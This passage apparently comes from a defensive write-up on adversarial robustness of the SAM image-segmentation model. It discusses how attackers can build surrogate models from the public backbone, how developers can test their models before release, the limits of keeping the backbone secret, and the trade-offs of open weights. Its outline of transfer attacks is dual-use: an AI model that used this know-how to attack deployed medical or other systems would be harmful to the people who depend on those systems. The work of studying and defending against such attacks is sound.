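Robust SAM trains on perturbations prepared in advance, and so does Gen-AF's published algorithm. Standard adversarial training generates new perturbations as the model changes. A model trained only on a fixed set may learn to ignore those perturbations and remain vulnerable to others.

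An attacker can't compute gradients on the defended weights of a private downstream model, but they can imitate the defence by downloading SAM, applying the same published method to similar images, and using the result as their surrogate. Arakelyan and colleagues showed that surrogates built from the same backbone can work almost as well as the victim model itself, at least when the victim's developer has trained only the new layers.

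Developers can run this test before release, with the advantage of knowing their own model's weights. A useful series of tests would start with random noise and MI-FGSM perturbations from each of SAM's three encoders, then add an imitation of the defended model, and finally a white-box attack. Qin and colleagues present VeSCA as a tool for such testing and note that its long running time matters less when developers test offline.

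### Hiding which model was used

Arakelyan and colleagues call for stricter practices in sharing and deploying pre-trained backbones, and they are particularly concerned about developers disclosing how they built their models. But their backbone attack worked well without those details, so developers would have to hide the backbone itself.

Keeping the base model secret would help somewhat, because perturbations computed on the wrong size of SAM encoder do much less damage. But SAM has only three encoder sizes, so an attacker who tries them in random order and can see whether each attempt works needs two attempts on average. Fine-tuned public models such as MedSAM add more candidates, but product names and research papers often reveal which model was used.

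Secrecy also has drawbacks for legitimate users. A hospital that doesn't know its software contains SAM can't tell whether a newly published attack affects it, and outside testers can't easily choose the right surrogate. A company can reasonably keep its exact preprocessing steps private, since users lose little and an attacker has one more thing to guess. But it shouldn't count that secrecy as protection when deciding whether the model is safe to use.

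It's too late to restrict SAM's weights, because withdrawing the official download wouldn't remove the copies others already hold. Restricting the weights would be more effective for future models. If a publisher offered its next encoder only as an online service, attackers would lose direct access to its gradients, but hospitals would have to send their scans to an outside company and couldn't fine-tune the encoder themselves.

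Open weights also help developers who have little data. SAM-Road, for example, was far less accurate when it started from ImageNet weights instead of SAM's. Defenders need the weights too, because Robust SAM and Gen-AF both work by modifying a public encoder. A publisher could keep these benefits and reduce the risk by releasing a hardened encoder alongside the ordinary one, with test results for both on clean and perturbed images. Developers could then decide whether the extra robustness was worth any loss of accuracy in their own field.
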